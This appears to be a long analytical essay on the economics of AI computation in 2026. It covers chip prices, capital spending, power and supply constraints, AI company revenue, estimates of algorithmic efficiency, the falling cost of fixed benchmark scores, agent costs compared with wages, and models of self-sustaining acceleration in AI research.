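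Better software also makes an old chip more valuable. In March 2026, Patel argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 was worth more than three years earlier. The chip performs the same number of operations per hour, but a better model can turn them into work that customers value more. The value of the last calculation rose for a few months in 2026, whereas Nordhaus had suggested that it falls about as fast as its cost.

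Some buyers were still paying high prices in the autumn. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its bookings, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* adds that this costs the company significantly more than its long-term contracts. The 2026 surge does not appear in Epoch AI's price-performance series, because the series stops at the end of 2025 and covers only chips, not the servers and buildings around them.

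### AI investment as a share of the economy

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their capital spending equaled 2.3 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), up from 1.33 percent in 2025. No American investment boom of the twentieth century was this large, and the nearest comparison is the railway boom after the Civil War.

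These numbers are less encouraging when we put them into the identity. If spending grew 2.2-fold and computing power sold grew about 2.5-fold, price-performance improved by only about 15 percent. The comparison is rough, since capital expenditures include buildings and equipment for chips that have not arrived yet. Still, it suggests that in 2026 a good part of the additional money went into higher prices and preparation rather than additional computation.

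The Indian Express reports that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, projects about $9 trillion of AI investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032. That is 3.2 percent of GDP a year. The table shows how soon spending would reach 10 percent of GDP, and then all of it, if it started at this share and grew faster than the economy by various margins.

| Yearly growth of spending relative to GDP | Years until 10% of GDP | Years until 100% of GDP |
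|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 13 |
| 10% | 12 | 36 |

Spending would become hard to sustain long before it reached all of GDP. All private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and vehicles, is less than a fifth of GDP, and AI spending that doubled every year would pass that level in about two and a half years. Foreign investors could fund part of it, but the world economy is only about four times the size of the American one, which leaves room for only two more doublings.

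The leading AI developers can grow faster than this limit allows for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep the total growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

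Computation would still grow exponentially if the industry kept its spending at a constant share of GDP. With the economy growing 2 percent a year and price-performance improving 32 percent, the amount of new computing power would rise by about 35 percent a year, doubling every two years and four months instead of every nine months. Growth would be slower still under Wright's law.

### Electricity, chip factories and local opposition

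The computation chips do per watt has grown at about the same rate as the computation they do per dollar, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same demand for electricity. Power use therefore rises with cumulative spending on hardware.

AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Stanford University figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The chips used 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment used the rest. If the total doubled every year, it would reach about 950 gigawatts by late 2030, roughly twice the average power use of the whole United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated that the largest single system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware.

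Patel expects power to be less of a problem in the United States than many people fear. Companies willing to pay can buy gas turbines and build their own supply, and electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of running an expensive chip. Patel expects the tightest limit by 2030 to come from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines for printing the finest patterns on silicon. Nearly all advanced AI chips also pass through one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, and three companies make most of the fast memory. Production can grow only as quickly as the slowest of these suppliers expands, so more spending can raise prices for a year or two without raising output much.

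Residents have begun to resist new data centres. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe protests over electricity bills, water and environmental damage. Many candidates in the November 2026 elections campaigned against data centres. Opposition can cancel a project or push it to another town, but it will most likely only delay growth in the total supply of computation. Sales figures would not show that delay immediately, because Epoch AI counts chips when suppliers deliver them, before anyone has switched them on.

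### What AI revenue can pay for

People who expect the boom to continue point out that AI increasingly pays for itself. Understanding AI finds that AI revenue has grown faster than investment over the past year, and considers the case for a bubble weaker than in 2025. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). At the start of 2025, it was spending two and a half times its revenue on computation.

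This revenue easily covers the computation that Anthropic uses now. It would also cover much of the company's next 12 months of commitments, which come to about $70 billion, and Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But its full commitments total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the current rate. When the total was $518 billion, about 80 percent of it was non-cancellable, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026).

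Anthropic's revenue growth has also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. The slower rate would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. But computation cost Anthropic 48 percent of its sales in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), and the $1.70 figure implies about 59 percent in the third. So higher prices for scarce capacity have already undone some of the improvement.

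For the AI industry as a whole, revenue growth looks much more encouraging than current revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US AI sector needs about $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10 percent return on its investment. Anthropic's current rate is about $68 billion a year and OpenAI's is near $50 billion. If these two companies' revenue is the starting point, it would have to grow 30-fold in six years, or about 76 percent a year. The sector's actual starting point and the growth required are uncertain, because cloud companies also earn AI revenue, some of it by renting chips to these same developers. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than 76 percent a year, but hardly any company of this size has kept up such growth for six years.

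In the meantime, the technology giants are making up the difference. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that because so much of the funding is debt, a fairly small fall in demand or in the value of the equipment could cause much larger losses. The consultancy Bain & Company concluded that productivity gains in existing markets would not justify current spending, and that companies would need new markets, such as AI-guided robots or new materials.

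A more ambitious argument is that AI will enlarge the whole economy, and so the amount people can invest. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, a key part of the investment case. Anthropic's economists have modelled three scenarios for US growth in 2030: 2.4 percent (modest), 5.4 percent (substantial) and 15.4 percent (extreme).

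Even the extreme scenario would not sustain the recent pace for long. If the economy grew by 15.4 percent every year from the outset, AI spending that started at 3.2 percent of GDP and doubled every year would exceed all of GDP after 6.3 years, compared with 5.1 years at 2 percent growth. To avoid this limit, the economy would have to grow almost as fast as the spending.

### What slower growth in computation would do to forecasts

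Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated how slower growth in computation would affect AI capability. METR's time horizon and training computation had both grown exponentially since 2019. Forecasters often extend the time horizon trend without considering whether computation will keep growing exponentially.

In their model, the horizon depends on computation and algorithms, and progress in algorithms also depends on computation because researchers need chips to test their ideas. When they combined this with the steady growth of both trends, they found that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of computation. If growth in computation slows, progress therefore slows too, both directly and because researchers can run fewer experiments.

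To see how much this matters, suppose that a model starts with a horizon of 12 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, and that the horizon doubles every seven months while computation grows fourfold a year. The last column gives the time until the model can handle a task that takes a person a working month (167 hours).

| Yearly growth in computation | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to reach one working month |
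|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 2× | 14 months | 4.4 years |
| 1.4× | 29 months | 9.2 years |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its future computation, which implied that its growth would slow. They found that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. By late 2026 the slowdown had not really begun. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November that OpenAI's spending on computation was still growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

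The seven-year delay also depends on the assumption that algorithms improve more slowly when growth in computation slows. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, a slowdown in chips would have only its direct effect, and the delay would be considerably shorter. The model excludes by construction the case in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce hardware.

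## Is a given AI capability getting cheaper faster than the frontier gets dearer?

Developers who cannot get more computation can try to get more out of each calculation, and they have become very good at this. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on difficult benchmarks fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of three to 18 a year.

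Better algorithms explain much of the fall in price. Researchers have studied their effect on training for longest. Algorithmic efficiency in training is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so if a developer needs a third as much computation as a year ago, efficiency has tripled.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a residual

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency rather than observing it directly. They measure how much performance improved, subtract the improvement due to additional computation, and credit the rest to algorithms. Economists calculate the Solow residual in much the same way, with capital and labour in place of computation.

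Whitfill and colleagues made such an estimate in their work on METR's time horizon. To isolate the effect of computation, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their training methods and differ mainly in how much computation went into them.

The following numbers, chosen to reproduce their result, show how the calculation works. The horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If its elasticity with respect to computation is 0.43, effective compute (computation times algorithmic efficiency) must have grown by 3.3^(1/0.43), or about 16-fold a year. Training computation grew about 4.5-fold, which leaves a factor of 3.5 for algorithms. That factor would be 6.6 with an elasticity of 0.35 and only 1.9 with 0.55, so a modest error in the elasticity changes the estimate of algorithmic progress severalfold.

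Solow's residual also includes any error in measuring the inputs. An economist who counts only hours worked will attribute the gains from a better-educated workforce to technology. In the same way, if a developer buys better training data, a researcher who counts only computation will attribute the improvement to better algorithms.

### Estimates from 1.6 to ten times a year

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is usually rounded to a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*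 (2026), Ho tries to include the later stages too and revises his view of the rate of improvement upward.

Two other teams retrained old designs instead of analysing historical records. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a modern model and measured each one's contribution. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment that combined model designs and public training data from different years.

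| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of leading models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | – |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |

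(The ranges are not strictly comparable. The first two are 95 percent intervals, Ho's is 80 percent, and the last covers one standard deviation.)

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Reinforcement learning and other late stages have brought large gains since 2024, but companies publish little about how much computation they use there. Ho therefore classes the 3.5-fold figure as mostly covering pretraining, while Cunningham and colleagues treat it as covering all of training.

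Small samples make these estimates very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, in a year. Ho discards such results as obvious outliers, but they show how little data supports any single line on these charts.

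The statistical models also rest on doubtful assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which he now calls clearly false. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Simpler comparisons still support a gain of several times a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge, from which Ho infers a gain of two- to fivefold a year. His tenfold figure is harder to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold gain between them, even though Ho points out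 that their designs don't look very different.

### Gains that grow with computation

When Ricardo's farmer improved the land, each portion of capital, from the first to the fourth, yielded 25 quarters more. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency similarly assume that a better method saves the same percentage of computation at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important innovation of the period.

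The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM after 2017. In one comparison, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more computation to reach. So the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Most other innovations each saved less than half of the computation, and their effect did not depend noticeably on scale.

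Extrapolating to the computation of leading models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the gain since 2012 as follows:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. The factor of 3.7 comes from the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, which also matters more at larger scales. Everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 percent a year.

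The measured rate of progress depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Suppose each model in a series of modern transformers is trained with more computation than the last. Because training computation grows about fourfold a year, the models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same size stays at twofold. Both calculations describe the same models, and neither requires any new invention during the series.

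If this is right, a slowdown in computation would slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept working at the same pace. It would also explain why small companies and universities gained much less from a decade of research than the largest developers.

However, the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation. It assumes that curves from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters continue over roughly five more orders of magnitude. The reconstructed gain is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated. Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete. Training computation hardly grew in the year before he wrote, so scale cannot explain why capabilities still improved, though better data might.

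### Better data counted as better algorithms

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the residual researchers call algorithmic progress comes mostly from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that developers had filtered, written or generated for the tasks they cared about. He compares Llama 2 to a child taking an exam with no preparation, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have drilled it for the questions.

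Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same computation, to see where the gains come from. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment did essentially this with public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, while the newest design cut it 3.7-fold.

These gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 design and data to the 2025 ones gave a gain of only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern among changes in design, where the combined gain was 7.9-fold but the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold.

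The result supports Millidge, but only for small models. Filtering may help a small model more because it has less room for useless text, whereas a large one can absorb almost everything. The test used fairly easy questions, and the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. It also undervalues design changes that mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down.

Data matters to the economics because developers pay for it. According to Millidge, the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Millidge thinks it plausible that such spending grows as fast as spending on computation. If it does, part of the apparent shift of the curve is movement along it, because developers are buying more data.

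Distillation hides an input in a similar way. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, and the small model then performs far better than its own training computation would suggest. Most estimates count only the small model's training computation and leave out the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training computation.

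Two estimates suggest how much progress would remain if training computation stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent a year leaves out improvements in data. The podcast's 57 percent includes them and holds computation constant, but comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. Both are well below the 200 percent that "threefold a year" implies, and both come from years when the number of researchers and the computation for their experiments were growing quickly.

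### The price of a fixed benchmark score

Users care about the price of getting an answer rather than the efficiency of training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of such prices they knew of. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest token price on archived pages of the firm Artificial Analysis. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). GPQA-Diamond has 138 prices for 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models.

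For each benchmark they estimated the equation

log(price) = b0 + b1 × log(odds of a correct answer) + b2 × time

Here b2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price when performance stays the same.

Their main results exclude any model that cost at least as much as an earlier one without scoring higher, since a careful buyer would not choose it. The table shows the factor by which the price fell each year.

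| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90 percent interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.8× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 1.6× |

The evidence that prices fell is strong for science and mathematics, but the software data are consistent with no fall. Prices also fell at different rates for different levels of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

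METR (2026) defines a similar measure as the lowest spending at which an agent reaches a chosen score, and notes that it is finite only if the agent can reach that score. A price index of this kind therefore leaves out anything that no earlier model could do at any price.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had reported much faster price falls in 2025, between nine- and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score. The largest difference in method is that they tracked the price per token. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but a new reasoning model writes five times as many, the price of an answer only halves. The price of the whole answer is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to use AI for a task. Their data also began earlier, when the market was new and prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included almost ten times fewer models per benchmark.

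### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A lower price can come from better algorithms, cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that offer the same model compete mainly on price, so they have little room for a markup, and the fall in open-weight prices should mostly reflect better technology. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware gives the effect of better algorithms. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives the effect of competition.

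| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Product (total fall in price) | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithms account for 70 percent of the fall in price on GPQA-Diamond, hardware for 21 percent and competition for 9 percent, measured in logarithms so that the parts add up. On the mathematics test, algorithms account for 48 percent and competition for 37 percent.

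The hardware factor is probably a little too high, because the paper assumes that the cost of a calculation falls by 30 percent a year. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, which lowers the cost by only 23 percent. Using that figure would leave a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms on GPQA-Diamond.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which models are included. When the calculation includes all open-weight models and not just the best-value ones, the algorithmic factor on GPQA-Diamond drops to 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. The paper attributes this kind of gap to many developers optimising for other things, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure estimates progress among the best-value models, not the typical model.

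The algorithmic factor is a residual too, and it includes distillation, better data, and computation that developers moved from running models to training them. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut the computation for each answer about tenfold by spending ten to a hundred times as much on training. So some of the fall in the price users see for old capabilities comes from heavier spending on training, and is not free of inputs either.

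### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the model with the highest score at each date. That cost rose three- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, even though the price per token generally fell. To show how this can happen, they give an example in which computation for a given answer gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best answer available costs ten times as much as before.

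The additional computation goes into larger models and longer reasoning. According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the leading models grew about 4,000-fold in size over seven years, and the number of tokens they generate for each task grew about 100,000-fold. If computation per token is proportional to size, computation per task rose 400-million-fold, or about 17-fold a year. This overstates the rise, since many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The falling price of computation could offset only a small part of the increase.

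A buyer with a fixed budget still benefits from progress, but with a growing delay. If the price of each capability falls by a factor of f every year after the capability appears, and the price of the newest capability rises by a factor of g every year, the best capability the buyer can afford advances at 1/(1 + log g/log f) times the speed of the frontier.

| Yearly fall in price of a given capability | Yearly rise in cost at the frontier | Speed of progress on a fixed budget, relative to the frontier |
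|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3× | 68% |
| 5× | 3× | 59% |
| 10× | 18× | 44% |
| 5× | 18× | 36% |

The paper's own regressions give a similar result for science questions. Among the best-value models, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA-Diamond grew about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold with price held constant, so higher spending per answer accounted for roughly half of the progress. Holding price constant made much less difference for mathematics and software. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved models on these tasks without directly making them more expensive to run.

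Falling prices may encourage more use. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. This is called the Jevons effect, and it occurs when the price elasticity of demand is above one, so that total spending rises as the price falls.

AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year. If the price of a given capability falls fivefold in that time, customers are buying about 15 times as much, which implies a price elasticity of demand of 1.7. If the price falls tenfold, the elasticity is about 1.5. Both figures are probably too high, because the models also improved and more people learned to use them. These changes shift the whole demand curve, while the Jevons effect is a movement along it.

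Benchmarking costs follow a similar pattern. The price of reaching any given score fell, but the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant and that of GPQA-Diamond rose. Costs stay high because evaluators test newer models, which produce longer reasoning. This is only loosely a Jevons effect, since the lower price does not lead evaluators to run a benchmark more often.

### The cost of an agent and the cost of a person

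Ord asked whether AI agents that complete longer tasks are also becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replace. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task divided by the time a person would need to do it. He used METR's chart of several agents' performance at different levels of spending to compare them with software engineers at $120 an hour.

For each agent, Ord finds a "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, each additional dollar extends the length of task the agent can handle by more than the last. Beyond it, returns diminish until extra spending adds almost nothing. Turgot had described the returns from a field in much the same terms. At their sweet spots, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 about $40. Costs were far higher near the limit of what the agents could do. GPT-5 cost about $13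 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half.

An agent at its 50 percent time horizon also fails half the time. If someone can recognise failures at no cost and try again, GPT-5's $120 becomes $240 for each hour of successful work. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high, so the comparison with wages is less reliable than the shape of the curves. He concludes, with moderate confidence, that hourly costs were rising with task length, and that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

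Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that such costs do not last, because the price of a given capability falls quickly. If it falls five- to tenfold a year, GPT-5's $120 an hour would become $12 to $24 after one year. This is a good answer for any particular task, but it does not refute Ord's point about the frontier, where a new and more expensive task replaces the old one each year.

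AI agents in 2026 are cheap on many tasks they can do reliably. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) looked at coding problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol always solved. At the highest effort setting, the average charge was $1.24, about what a software developer earns in one minute at the mean US wage of $71.20 an hour. The cost rose to $4.62 when it included the value of the user's time spent waiting for the answer.

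The comparison is less favourable when failures are counted. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write training tasks for other models, and included the cost of rejected work. A session took 41 to 48 minutes, but each usable task took 202 to 410 minutes of sessions. Each usable task cost $4.81 to $27.69, as much as four to 23 minutes of the same developer's time. In *AgentTime* (2026), which set every agent to maximum effort, an average run cost about $4.50 with Sol, $13.50 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $18 with OpenAI's Astra.

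On long AI research tasks, the last small gain in performance was by far the most expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave each model three attempts and recorded the best. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 per attempt, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. Claude therefore cost more than five times as much for a score about 2 percent higher. But $89.90 is only about what a developer earns in an hour and a quarter, so the price matters less to the choice than the value of the small improvement and the time someone must spend checking the result.

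## Can AI overcome diminishing returns in AI research?

AI agents have done AI research at a cost of up to $89.90 per attempt. When such agents find a way to get the same results from less computation, their developer can use the freed computation to run more agents, which then look for further savings. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so returns diminish as the remaining ones get harder to find. AI can overcome diminishing returns only if each improvement adds enough research capacity to find the next, harder one. If it does, progress speeds up even without more chips or human researchers. This is called self-sustaining acceleration.

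### When the loop speeds up

In the idea production function, technology A grows at the rate R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and let A be their efficiency. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ / A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than one. At r = 1, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency, which is just enough to double the effort again. The unit of A matters less than it did for transistors, because doubling A must now mean doubling the number of AI researchers.

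The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 43 months | 21 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.89 | 0.72 | 19 days | 3.5 years |

If r is below one, progress slows down, but the loop still helps a lot. With r at 0.83, a constant number of human researchers would take 2.3 times as long to achieve each doubling as the one before.

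At r = 1.89, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 3.6 years. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why this cannot describe a real feedback loop. AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes time because someone has to design, train and test the next system. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so efficiency stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. If a round eventually takes a month and always doubles efficiency, growth settles at about 4,000-fold a year until efficiency approaches some physical or algorithmic limit.

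### Estimates of the return to research

Tadepalli collects published estimates of r for several kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (another estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The range for r lies entirely above 1 only for language models. Even this is weak evidence, because r is calculated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as it was for chips, and nobody measures either well. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.

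Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that they support almost any conclusion. If effort tripled each year, Ho's tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of 2.1, while the 57 percent yearly gain from the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment would imply 0.41. Gundlach and colleagues found a yearly gain of 9 percent after excluding gains from scale and better data, which would imply an r of only 0.08. Their estimate may be the most relevant to the loop, because the number of chips is fixed.

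Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI already does much of the research, effort has grown faster than the number of staff, and estimates of r based on staff numbers are too high.

### The threshold of 15 percent per index point

An estimate of r alone cannot settle whether the loop speeds up today, because AI does not yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much a better model adds to research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

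return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is about 1, as above. They assume that efficiency raises capability as much as training computation does, so the last term is again about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

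To see why, suppose efficiency rises 2.7-fold, which is one unit of the natural logarithm. Models then gain 6.5 points. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, continuously compounded, effort also rises about 2.7-fold. With r at 1, that is just enough to raise efficiency another 2.7-fold.

The paper estimates the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point raised it by about 9 percent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The product of the three terms is then about 0.56. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost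 12-fold over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and it covers only the productivity of engineers, while research also needs computation. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and that share measures its contribution, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by only about 59 percent, or 3 percent per index point.

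A higher return to research would change this conclusion, however. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent estimate. The conclusion therefore depends as much on how fast efficiency is growing, which is disputed, as on the survey.

The authors also think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points probably understates the latest ones. If the uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the next eight, the overall average would still be 9 percent per point, but the average over the last eight would be about 13 percent. Their model therefore allows for self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

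### More kinds of task and more AI researchers

The simple version of the loop treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model (October 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

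Self-sustaining acceleration requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computation for the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that only humans can do still limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computation is spread over more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

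Each condition has its own return to research, which must exceed one. For efficiency, it is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, both in logarithms per year:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. In METR's tasks, long ones are rare enough that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. Better software accounts for 46 percent of the horizon's growth and additional computation for the rest. The return on capability is then

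(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.93 is the yearly logarithmic growth of the horizon. The 0.39 is one minus the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Without rounding the inputs, the result is 3.45.

The exponent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks as short as one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52. The capability return would then be about 1.4, still above one, so capability looks less likely than efficiency to limit the loop.

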